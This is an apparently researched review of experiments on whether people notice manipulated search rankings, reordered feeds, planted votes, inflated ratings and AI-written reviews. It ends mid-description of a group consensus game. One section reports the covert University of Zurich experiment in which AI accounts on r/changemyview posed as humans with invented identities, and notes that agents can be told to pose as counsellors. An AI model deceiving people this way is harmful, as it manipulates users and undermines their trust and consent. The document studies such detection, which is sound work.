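A single opposing result seems to have been enough to make a biased page look balanced. The drop from 25% to 15% could be due to chance, but the drop to zero is too large for that. The true rate in the third experiment could still have been as high as about 5%, because only 68 people saw a biased order. When a much larger online sample saw the same order, some people did notice the bias. Epstein and Robertson attributed this to the online participants' greater experience with the internet.

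These figures don't include a false alarm rate. People in the control group answered the same question, and some of them may well have reported bias in an unbiased list. Without their rate, we can't tell how much of the 8.6% reflects real detection.

### Warning people about the order

Epstein and colleagues repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people in the days before the British election in spring 2015, replacing Abbott and Gillard with David Cameron and Ed Miliband. They published the results in 2017. A third of the participants searched without any warning. Another third saw a banner with a caution symbol, showing which candidate the current page of rankings favoured. The last third saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

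The measure in the final column below is more intuitive than the vote shift. It is the number of people who switched to the favoured candidate minus the number who switched away, divided by the number who saw a biased order.

| Warning | Showed awareness | Vote shift | Net switchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.1% | 39.0% | 19% |
| Banner | 21.5% | 22.1% | 11% |
| Banner and labels | 23.4% | 13.8% | 6.5% |

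The 8.1% without a warning matches the share in an audit of hotel ratings on Booking.com. Adding labels to the banner did not significantly change awareness, but it reduced the vote shift further.

Most of the overall reduction happened among people the test classed as unaware. Their vote shift fell from 36.8% without a warning to 23.6% with the banner and 13.3% with the labels. The test evidently missed many people who had taken in the message, since they can hardly have been responding to warnings they never saw.

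Participants who saw the labels also spent more time on lower-ranked pages, with a jump at the sixteenth result, where the labels switched from one candidate to the other. The banner alone did not significantly change reading patterns.

A warning has to be specific to work this well. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on vaccine searches in which a general notice that results might be misleading had little or no effect unless it came with clear factual information. Writing a specific warning requires knowing which side the list favours. In the Cameron–Miliband experiment, four people had rated every page in advance for how strongly it favoured either candidate. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would estimate bias automatically, but it would have to detect slant in text, and they cite research in which trained human coders identified biased language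 with less than 60% accuracy.

Changing the list worked better than warning about it. The neutral group saw results that alternated between the two candidates, and the overall split of its votes barely changed. Of 400 people without a warning, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, a net change of 3%. Epstein and colleagues compare this to an equal-time rule for broadcasters. Alternating the results protects people who notice nothing, and it is easiest to apply in the situation they tested, with two sides and equally many pages for each. For a question with many sides, or one where the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, strict alternation would itself distort the results.

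### Noticing without resisting

Without a warning, the vote shift was larger among participants who showed awareness of the bias (67.9%) than among the rest (36.8%). In the 2015 online experiment, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, 45.0% against 36.3%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people treated the bias as a recommendation, taking Miliband's higher ranking as a sign that he was good. A warning would undermine that inference because it is negative. In the group that saw only the banner, the pattern did reverse, with a shift of 16.7% among participants who were aware of the bias and 23.6% among the others. In the group that also saw labels, the shifts were close, at 15.9% and 13.3% respectively.

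This striking result rests on few people. The confidence interval around 67.9% runs from 50.6% to 85.2%, which implies a starting base of only about 28 voters. The researchers also didn't assign who would notice the slant, so people who noticed it may have differed from the others in ways that also made them easier to persuade.

Another possible explanation is the awareness test, which counted phrases such as "biased" and "skewed", but also "mostly negative" and "most of the articles were positive". A participant who complained that most of the articles about Cameron were negative would count as aware of a biased ranking, but she may have concluded only that Cameron had a bad record. In that case, noticing the pattern would have moved her vote further, because she attributed it to the candidate and not to the order of the results.

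Either way, awareness of a slant did not protect these participants. What helped was somebody telling them that the slant came from the ranking.

### From a mock engine to an election

Epstein has concluded from this work that Google has a large effect on real elections. In *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein (2023) testified to a US Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. He wrote in ProMarket that Google had likely been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections.

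In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that the original study exaggerates the effect. She mainly objects to the vote shift measure, which adds together the movement towards both candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. Epstein and Robertson describe it as the proportion of undecided voters whom a biased ranking can sway. In their online experiment, the favoured candidates gained 260 votes among the 1,400 people who saw a biased order, or about 19%, half of the reported 37.1%.

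Zweig is right about the description. The problem has less effect on the formula Epstein and Robertson use to estimate what winning margin a search engine could overturn, at least with two evenly matched candidates. Suppose 1,000 undecided voters are split equally and a biased ranking moves 185 of them from B to A. A then leads 685 to 315, a margin of 370 votes, or 37%. Each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so the doubled figure happens to be right for the formula.

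This no longer works with three candidates, and the only experiment in a live campaign had three. Epstein and Robertson worried that Americans might be unusually easy to sway about an old Australian election, so in 2014 they recruited more than 2,000 undecided voters in India who had not yet voted in that year's national election. The vote shift was 10.6%. Zweig calculates that the favoured candidate gained between 2% and 4% of all the people in each group, which she still considers important in a close race.

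In the Indian experiment, the study's headline figure of "20% or more" depends on excluding participants who moved away from the candidate the ranking favoured, which raises the shift to 19.8%. Epstein and Robertson reasoned that a search engine could learn to identify such people and show them something else. The frequently quoted 80% is the figure for moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, one of many overlapping groups that the researchers compared. Zweig objects that anyone who examines enough subgroups will find an extreme one by chance. The confidence interval for this group, from 62.5% to 97.5%, implies that it included only about 20 people.

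In their 2017 paper, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues call their results an upper bound on the effect in real elections. Participants saw the most biased order the researchers could construct, saw it only once, could not change the search query, and mostly had no strong views about the candidates. In the 2015 online experiment, people who said they knew the candidates well shifted only half as much as the others (19.3% against 38.7%). Showing the results only once could have understated the effect, because real voters search repeatedly and small shifts might accumulate. But the experiments cannot support an estimate of millions of votes. They also provide no evidence that Google's rankings were biased, which outside audits would need to test.

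These criticisms weaken the findings on awareness much less. A subtler bias than the one in the experiments should be harder to notice. Higher stakes did not obviously make people more likely to notice, since Epstein reports that 99.5% of the Indian participants showed no awareness of the bias. But that figure comes from the same insensitive test as the others, so it is better evidence that very few participants objected to the bias than that very few noticed it.

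### Position and attention

The order of a list can affect people without changing their opinion of anything on it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts. Each screenshot had ten posts, and participants had two minutes to pick one to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that each one appeared at different ranks for different people but kept the same neighbours.

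Moving a post from the top to somewhere in ranks 6 to 10 cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%. For example, if 30 people in 100 would pick a post at the top, roughly 20 would pick it in the lower position. But a post's rank did not significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was.

Afterwards, participants ticked the reasons for their choices on a list. They rarely ticked the post's position, even though it was one of the options. Some may have described their reasoning honestly. A person who finds three interesting posts near the top and stops reading has, as far as she can tell, chosen them for their content, even though she never compared them with the posts further down.

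Each participant saw only one version of each screenshot, so the experiment did not test whether people notice a change. It does explain why they might dismiss a change they learn about. A user who learns that someone has reordered her feed can truthfully say that she picks posts for their content, and conclude that the new order did not affect her.

### Reordering live feeds

Most people know their own social media feed much better than a mock search engine they use once, so they might notice a change to their feed sooner.

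*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed before it appeared. The language model GPT-3.5 then scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. Posts that expressed at least four counted as targets. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, but it could sort posts by meaning within seconds and without a human editor.

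After three days of normal use, the extension pushed target posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. Control groups kept their original feeds. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and at first about one in ten was a target. Pushing target posts down cut exposure to them by 91%. Adding posts raised exposure by 23%, or about four extra target posts a day based on these averages.

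After a week, people shown fewer target posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and people shown more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. While using the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness, and the second group reported more.

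In the final survey, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. The control groups gave almost the same answers, so the other quarter did not necessarily notice the change.

| Experiment | Noticed no effect: altered feed | Noticed no effect: original feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer target posts | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| More target posts | 72.9% | 73.7% |

If every other answer counts as a detection, d′, which is zero for guessing, is about 0.09 for the first experiment and 0.02 for the second. Many of the other answers were vague or unrelated to the treatment. Some people said Twitter "seemed better organized", and 4.1% reported more political content, but these answers were spread evenly across all the groups. The researchers also trained a statistical classifier to tell from an answer's wording whether its writer had received an altered feed, but it did no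 better than chance.

However, the question asked was "Did the Chrome extension affect your experience on Twitter/X in any way?", which doesn't mention the order of posts. Someone who noticed that her feed had become calmer might have attributed the change to the news, or to X itself, and answered no. A direct question about hostile political posts might have separated the groups better. It might also have prompted people to remember a change they had not noticed at the time, but comparison with the control groups would have helped to reveal this.

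Participants had also agreed to take part in a study and installed an extension for it, though the researchers told them only the essentials about the study's purpose. This made the change less covert than one that a platform or an intruder might make, because ordinary users have no such extension to suspect and don't expect a survey. But people who have consented to an experiment may also accept oddities that would annoy them elsewhere. The extension delayed the first loading of the feed by about three seconds, and only 2.8% of participants mentioned a slowdown. The delay was the same in every group, so it could not reveal the treatment.

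Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same approach on a larger scale, altering people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for several months around the same election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings and the rest received one of five alternatives, all meant to encourage more constructive content. On average, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties.

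Stray and colleagues describe their participants as "blinded", but none of the outcomes they registered in advance measures whether anyone noticed the change. Such a measure could have provided the best evidence so far on whether people notice a lasting change to a feed they use every day.

The closest measure is a set of four questions about people's recent experiences on social media. Those with altered feeds gave slightly worse answers than the control group, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was clearest under two rankings that brought in posts from outside the user's normal feed. One added news stories, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes. A ranking that only moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down caused no significant decline. This fits the idea that people react more to unfamiliar items than to a new order of familiar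 ones, although the differences are small and the rankings also varied in content. A worse experience also doesn't establish detection, because a user can enjoy her feed less without suspecting that anyone has altered it. Participants with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out of the study than the control group.

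## Do users notice planted votes and inflated scores

A vote total is as hard to check as the order of a feed, because a reader sees one number and cannot see what honest votes alone would have produced. People can catch an inflated score more easily if they have another score to compare it with. A guest who has just rated a hotel knows what score she gave, and some people come across two versions of the same score. They cannot make either comparison when a planted vote is hidden in a large total. In two well-documented cases, at a hotel booking site and a film ticket seller, people caught inflated scores by making one of these comparisons.

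### How one early vote grows

Suppose a covert account upvotes a new Reddit post, so a reader sees a slightly higher score. She may take the score as a sign that the post is good and vote it up too, which researchers call herding, or she may decide that the post doesn't deserve its score and vote it down. Her vote then changes the score that the next reader sees.

The planted vote also changes the post's position. Under the formula Reddit used in 2014, going from one net vote to two raised a post as much as being 226 minutes newer would have (750 × log 2), while going from 100 to 101 had the effect of only about three minutes. More people see a post in a higher position, and because most votes on Reddit are up-votes, more readers usually means a higher score, even if none of them pay attention to the score.

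Deleting the planted vote that evening would lower the score by one but leave all the real votes it had helped attract.

### Experiments with single votes

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured herding on a live, unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments an extra up-vote, gave others an extra down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

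The first person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched comment. The final ratings of comments with a planted up-vote were 25% higher on average. Comments with a planted down-vote got more down-votes, but they also got more up-votes from people who seem to have thought the rating unfair. The two reactions cancelled out, so the planted down-vote had no lasting effect on average.

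This site listed comments by time, not popularity, so a planted vote didn't give a comment a better position, and people must have reacted to the score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers also checked whether the planted votes had merely attracted more generous voters, and found little sign of this. Voters within the same groups gave a larger share of up-votes than before, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

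Herding also depended on the topic. It appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern, and the economist Matthew Jackson told MIT News that it needed more research.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* reports different results from Reddit, where votes do affect position. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program picked a new post every two minutes and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing. A second program did the same with comments. The researchers recorded each score four days later and subtracted their own vote.

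| Where | Planted vote | Effect on the average final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed site, comments | Up | +25% |
| Unnamed site, comments | Down | No lasting effect |
| Reddit, posts | Up | +11% |
| Reddit, posts | Down | −5% |
| Reddit, comments | Up | No clear effect |
| Reddit, comments | Down | −37% |

Users of the unnamed site corrected planted down-votes, but Reddit users did not. A likely reason is that people have to see an item to correct its score. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so in a long thread a single down-vote could push a new comment out of sight. On the unnamed site, the comment stayed where it was, and people who disagreed with its score could vote it back up. The sociologist Duncan Watts described this as "friends" stepping in, since users there had a social network that Reddit mostly lacked. He also wondered whether the site's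 users were unusually positive, which might make them quicker to undo a down-vote than to question an up-vote.

These averages don't show how uneven the effect was. Most Reddit posts finished with a score of 2 or less whether or not they received a planted vote. The 11% increase came largely from the minority of posts that became popular, and a post with a planted up-vote was 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000 than one without a planted vote. A typical user therefore had nothing to notice, and users whose posts reached 2,000 had good reason to think they had earned the score.

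Delaying the planted vote by up to an hour made little difference to its effect on posts. This surprised the researchers, because a later vote should have less effect if early votes matter most. But most posts attract so few votes that a post may still have had almost none an hour later. Comments fitted the expected pattern better, since an up-vote planted after an hour had no reliable effect on them.

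### A music chart turned upside down

A single vote is a small change that people could easily overlook. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested a much larger change by reversing an entire popularity chart.

The researchers used a website they had built for earlier experiments. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes it in detail. Visitors chose songs from a menu of 48 by unknown bands. They listened to each song they chose, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it. Some visitors saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Others saw no counts, and the researchers used their choices to measure how appealing each song was on its own. The site also ran several separate copies of the chart, or "worlds", each with its own visitors and counts. Visitors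 did not know that other worlds existed, so they could not have compared their chart with anyone else's.

In the 2008 experiment, which had 12,207 participants, the researchers let real download counts build up and then inverted them in some worlds. The least popular song got the count of the most popular one, the second least popular got the count of the runner-up, and so on. Later downloads by visitors added to the false counts.

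Most songs that the researchers had moved up gained downloads, and most that they had moved down lost them. But the very best songs recovered over time, so the reversed order did not hold across the whole chart. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall, and their downloads tracked the songs' appeal less closely.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can work. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices slightly raise the better option's count, which gives later people a reason to choose it too, and it may eventually take the lead.

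The music site was a favourable setting for this. Visitors had to play a song before downloading it, so everyone who added to a download count had heard at least some of it. On a discussion site, people can vote on a headline without reading the article. The music site also had only 48 songs, and even the lowest-ranked one stayed on the menu, whereas a low-ranked Reddit comment can drop out of view.

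Inflated counts can also draw people to products with a practical use. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* describes an experiment in which Hanson and Putler increased the download counters of randomly chosen software. The programs with the largest increases attracted significantly more real downloads.

### Correction without suspicion

The experiments with planted votes and inverted charts recorded only what people did. Nobody asked the voters or the music listeners whether the numbers seemed wrong, so neither study can be used to calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

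People can help correct a false score or ranking without suspecting that anyone tampered with it, so correction is not good evidence of detection. A person who votes up a comment with a score of −1 may think that another reader was too harsh. A listener who skips the song at the top of the chart may think that other people have poor taste. The fall in total downloads in the inverted worlds is also ambiguous. Some visitors may have stopped trusting the chart, but others may have tried two or three songs from the top, disliked them and left.

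People who don't correct an inflated score may still have noticed it. In the search engine experiments, participants who showed awareness of a biased ranking moved towards the favoured candidate at least as much as the others did.

People may also be poor judges of whether a score has affected them. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* cites a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on their own. The researchers used a program to cast about 129,000 votes on the site in five months. They checked periodically that Reddit had not blocked their accounts and concluded that it had counted every vote. But they cast the votes at random, and a campaign for one product or politician would leave more of a pattern.

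### Guests who saw their own scores

Users noticed inflated ratings on Booking.com. In *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear*, Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three booking sites. Booking.com rated low- to medium-quality hotels significantly higher than the other two sites did, by up to 37%. With a 37% increase, a hotel rated 5 out of 10 elsewhere would have almost 7 on Booking.com.

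The inflation came from the way the site calculated each guest's score. Guests rated several aspects of their stay on a form, and the site computed an overall score from their answers. The lowest possible score, from a guest who chose the worst option every time, was 2.5 out of 10. Such a floor raises the scores of bad hotels and has little effect on good ones, which makes the two look more alike.

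A traveller comparing hotels had no reason to suspect that the scores were inflated, but a guest who had just left a review could compare the score published beside it with her own opinion of the stay. Eslami and colleagues found 162 users who had independently discovered the inflation. Many used their reviews to discuss the rating system instead of the hotel. They warned other travellers, tried to work out how the site calculated the scores, and tried to compensate for the bias. Some wrote that they no longer trusted the site.

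These guests could compare the record with what they had meant to say, as a voter can with a printed ballot. They also had an advantage over a voter who complains to a poll worker, because the next guest could read the public reviews.

The study does not show how likely a guest was to notice, because the researchers looked for people who had written about the inflation. Many others may have seen an odd score and ignored it, or never looked at the score. The 162 people are also very few for a site with millions of reviews. The comparison can detect only changes to individual scores, so it would have missed half a point added to each hotel's average.

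Users have continued to complain about Booking.com's rating form. InsideHook's *Does One of the Biggest Travel Booking Sites Inflate Its Ratings?* reports that a Reddit user posted a screenshot of the form to point out a quirk that may keep guests from singling out a truly terrible stay.

### Rounded-up stars at Fandango

Fandango, an American film ticket site, inflated its average ratings after collecting users' scores, so a user could not detect the change by remembering the score she gave. In 2015 Walt Hickey, a journalist at the data news site FiveThirtyEight, looked at 510 films with tickets on sale there. According to Techdirt's *Fandango Games Movie Reviews*, 98% of the 437 films with at least one review had three stars or more, and 75% had four or more.

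Hickey then found the average rating in the code of Fandango's web pages, where few visitors would look. The stars on the screen were often higher. Rounding to the nearest half star turns 4.1 into 4, but Fandango displayed 4.5. HuffPost's *Fandango's Movie Ratings Are Full Of Crap, Says FiveThirtyEight* reported that one film gained a full star for no apparent reason. Fandango described the rounding as a bug.

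Rounding can explain only a small part of the high ratings, although HuffPost attributed them to it. If averages are spread evenly over tenths of a star, always rounding up to the next half star adds 0.2 stars on average. Without rounding, nearly all the films would still have had averages above 2.5. In CMU Statistics' *Fandango movie ratings*, a teaching exercise built on Hickey's data, students consider whether rounding can account for the gap between Fandango and other sites, and if not, what else might.

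One possible explanation for high average ratings is that the people who choose to leave ratings are not typical. People who buy a ticket have usually picked a film they expect to like. Zhu, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions*, call this self-selection bias and note that people with extreme experiences are the most likely to leave reviews. This bias makes manipulation harder to notice because readers are used to high averages on honest sites. A film with 4.5 stars looked normal on Fandango because three-quarters of the reviewed films there had four or more.

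Zhu and colleagues also built a mock hotel booking site that showed, beside the reviews, how experienced the reviewers were, how strong their emotions were, and which aspects of the stay they mentioned. People who used this version were significantly more aware of bias in the ratings. The researchers designed it to reveal unrepresentative reviewers, though, so a planted review from an apparently experienced traveller might still look legitimate.

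### Telling a fake review from a real one

Reviews include text as well as a rating, so readers who could recognise a fake review from its text could discount its rating.

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 British adults to judge 50 short reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon, and ChatGPT o1 wrote the other half in a similar style. Participants knew the purpose of the study and judged one review at a time.

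Participants judging whether reviews were real or fake were right 50.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the AI-written reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.04, where zero means they could not tell the two apart. Their average confidence was 67 on a 100-point scale. Participants who were more confident were no more accurate, and neither were those who used AI models more often.

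Participants tended to distrust glowing reviews and believe critical ones. This helped them catch fake five-star reviews but also led them to reject real ones, so it barely improved their overall accuracy. It also left them vulnerable to fake negative reviews, which a business might use against a competitor.

Such judgements would be nearly useless on a real site. Meng and colleagues cite a British government estimate that at least one in ten product reviews on shopping sites is probably fake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake and a reader performs as the participants did. She flags 36 of the fakes and 308 of the genuine reviews. About one in ten of her flags is correct, roughly what she would get by flagging reviews at random.

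Other results from 2026 are a little more encouraging. Lancaster University's *Text editions* reports on an online test of telling AI-written reviews from human ones, which had 7,066 scored responses by July 2026. The average score was 9.71 out of 15, or about 65%, compared with 7.5 for guessing between two answers. People who seek out such a test may be better at it than most shoppers, and the overall score does not show how often they caught fakes or mistook real reviews for fakes. Still, they did clearly better than chance, which suggests that detection depends on the reviews and the readers.

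*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who accuse books of being written by AI, summarises research on whether people can recognise AI-written text. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people identified AI-written personal profiles 50–52% of the time. In another study, training people to recognise AI text raised their accuracy to only about 55%. But people who use AI models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific signs in the text.

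That seems to conflict with the finding that familiarity with AI did not help in the product review experiment. The reviews' length may explain the difference. Real ones averaged 36 words and AI-written ones 66, which is too short to show much of a writer's habits. Also, few participants in a sample of the general public would have been daily users of AI. An expert reader may therefore recognise an AI-written book but be unable to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short review.

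Recognising AI text also differs from recognising a fake review, since a paid human can write a dishonest review and a real customer can use an AI model to tidy up an honest one. The Amazon reviews in the experiment counted as real because people had written them, but nobody had confirmed that they had used the products.

AI models did no better as judges. Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven leading models from early 2025, which together caught about 9% of the fakes. One model called every review real. Current models are much more capable, so this result may no longer hold. The models also saw only one review at a time, while statistical methods for finding purchased ratings look for patterns across many accounts.

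### When a few false reviews matter

If readers can't pick out false reviews, the damage depends largely on how many honest reviews the product has. One false five-star rating gives a product with no other ratings a perfect average, but if the product already has ten honest ratings averaging two stars, it raises the average only to about 2.3.

Fujisaki and Yang examined what happens next in a computer simulation, with no human participants. Their imaginary site has 50 items of different quality. Each starts with zero, two, five or ten honest reviews. A malicious reviewer then gives five stars to the worst item and one star to the best. After that, honest users arrive one at a time and choose an item to rate, with a preference for items whose displayed average is high:

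probability of choosing item i = exp(β × rᵢ) / sum of exp(β × r) over all items

Here rᵢ is the item's displayed average, and β sets how strongly people follow it. The simulation used β values from 1.5 to 4. The table applies the rule, with β at 2.5, to an item whose honest ratings average two stars. The last column shows how much one false five-star rating multiplies the item's odds of being rated next.

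| Honest ratings | Average after the false rating | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2 |

In the simulation, the two false ratings did the most harm when items started with no honest reviews. The effect was much smaller with two per item and almost disappeared with five to ten, at least as measured by overall rating error. The false ratings were better at promoting the worst item than at demoting the best one.

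Fujisaki and Yang also added contrarian users, who prefer to rate items with low averages. Making 10% of users contrarian removed much of the damage, and adding more helped only a little. Contrarians were good at stopping the worst item from rising but less reliable at helping the best item recover. As in the music experiment, no one suspected manipulation, since the simulated users had no concept of it. The ratings recovered because honest users kept arriving and some of them looked beyond the top of the list.

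The paper suggests that sites hold back popularity figures until an item has enough honest reviews, an idea related to hiding vote counts until people have voted. The simulation supports this only in principle, because it assumes that every other reviewer is honest and that a single attacker acts once, at the start. A product with ten honest reviews is fairly safe from that attacker, but not from someone who controls thirty accounts.

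## Do people recognise AI agents in discussions and group decisions

An AI agent that joins a discussion gives other people more evidence than a planted vote does. They can read its arguments, ask it questions and look through its old posts. But the discussion looks normal, so to detect the agent, people have to work out that one of the participants isn't a person.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

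On r/changemyview, a Reddit community with about 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", and an account's public delta count is a record of how persuasive it has been.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its users, its moderators or Reddit. The accounts made 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a report by the news site 404 Media.

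The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software picked out new posts that AI models could answer without recent information and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of the system. The first saw only the post. The second also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. The winning reply usually went up about 15 minutes after the post.

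Some of the replies included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a rape survivor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter, and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| AI with personal details | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
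| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The AI percentages come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they left out posts that were later deleted. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives about 8%, which is lower than the AI percentages but still well above the human rate. The comparison is also between ordinary users, who write one reply and post it, and a system that chose the best of 16. A delta shows only that the poster said the argument had changed their mind, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

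The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it. They wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the community on April 26 (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

### How much the silence means

In the draft, the researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This absence of complaints does not show that nobody noticed, and the researchers did not report surveying any users or explain how they looked for concerns. Some users may have suspected AI but stopped replying, sent a private report, or decided that a good argument deserved an answer regardless of who wrote it.

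The community's own rules may also have kept people quiet. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators explained that Rule 3 did not prevent users from discussing the fake AI accounts named in the announcement, evidently because they expected people to think it did. Someone who suspected that a comment in an ordinary thread was written by AI could have had the same worry and said nothing.

The silence still puts some limit on how many people were suspicious. If something has not happened in n cases, its true rate is unlikely to be much above 3/n. With 1,061 posts and no voiced concerns, users probably voiced suspicion on fewer than 0.3% of posts. The share of posts on which somebody was suspicious is then

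share with suspicion = share with voiced suspicion / chance that suspicion gets voiced

If people voice their suspicions one time in 20, somebody could have been suspicious on up to 6% of the posts. If they voice them one time in 100, the figure rises to 28%. Nobody has measured how often r/changemyview users voice their suspicions. An estimate of how often they accuse human commenters of being bots would help, because a lack of accusations is much stronger evidence that nobody was suspicious in a community where people make them freely.

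There is a separate reason to think that most readers suspected nothing. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The comments had a recognisable style as a group. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or ethnicity, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster. They were more adversarial than human replies in the same community and relied more on authority, especially outside sources.

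But the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so a reader almost never saw two of them together. People go to r/changemyview for confident, well-sourced replies, so a single one was unlikely to look suspicious. The pattern would have been easier to see in an account's history, since the 33 accounts in the archive averaged 46 comments each, but a user would have needed a reason to look.

### The accounts that Reddit caught

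Reddit's own systems detected far more of the AI accounts than the public silence would suggest. Ho (2025) reported in The Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that, according to the researchers, Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of their initial 34 accounts within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still post, but other users don't see its posts.

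The moderators' announcement fits this version of events, since it lists 13 accounts that were still active and mentions others that Reddit had already removed. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The exact sequence is less certain, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* mentions "some confusion over the order of events".

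Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, nevertheless said that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Both statements can be true if Reddit identified the accounts as fake without realising that a single research team ran them.

Reddit caught 21 of the 34 accounts, a detection rate of 62%. The false alarm rate is unknown, because Reddit has not published how many genuine new users it shadow-banned over the same period. Reddit credits its safety teams and automated tools for the detections, but reports from suspicious users could also have contributed.

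The experiment continued even though 62% of its accounts were detected. The 13 surviving accounts made about 10 to 15 posts a day in a community that averaged 7,000, or roughly 0.2% of the activity. The shadow bans also make the lack of questions from users harder to interpret, because users could not see any comment that an account made after its ban.

### Tests where the researcher knows the answer

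Controlled tests also suggest people are poor at recognising agents. In the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, the human teammates whom participants mistook for agents outnumbered the agents they caught.

People were no better at recognising AI-written product reviews in the experiment by Meng and colleagues. In other tests, training has helped only a little. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) cites similar survey and experimental evidence that people are poor at identifying automated accounts.

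In a conversation, unlike with a product review, people can ask whether they are dealing with an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) examines how people probe for this and whether models disclose it. An agent told by its operator to pose as a trauma counsellor can't be relied on to answer honestly, so asking is most useful with agents not designed to deceive.

Groups may be better judges than individuals. On r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community, members submit images, videos and audio clips and decide together whether each one is genuine. Anyone who calls an item AI-made has to explain why. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) draws on 7,945 of these posts and more than 288,000 comments. According to Elmas, pooling judgements makes up for the noise in individual ones. But members of r/RealOrAI are looking for fakes and can examine a picture for a telltale hand or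 shadow, whereas people reading a political argument usually aren't looking for fakes.

### A game with human and AI players

These tests don't measure how much unrecognised agents can affect a group's decisions. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by varying the number of agents in groups of 24 players.

All the players saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired them at random, and each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a similarity score. Higher scores earned the human players more money. There was no correct description, so the players did best by gradually settling on a shared one. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, with instructions to maximise their points but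 none to steer the group.

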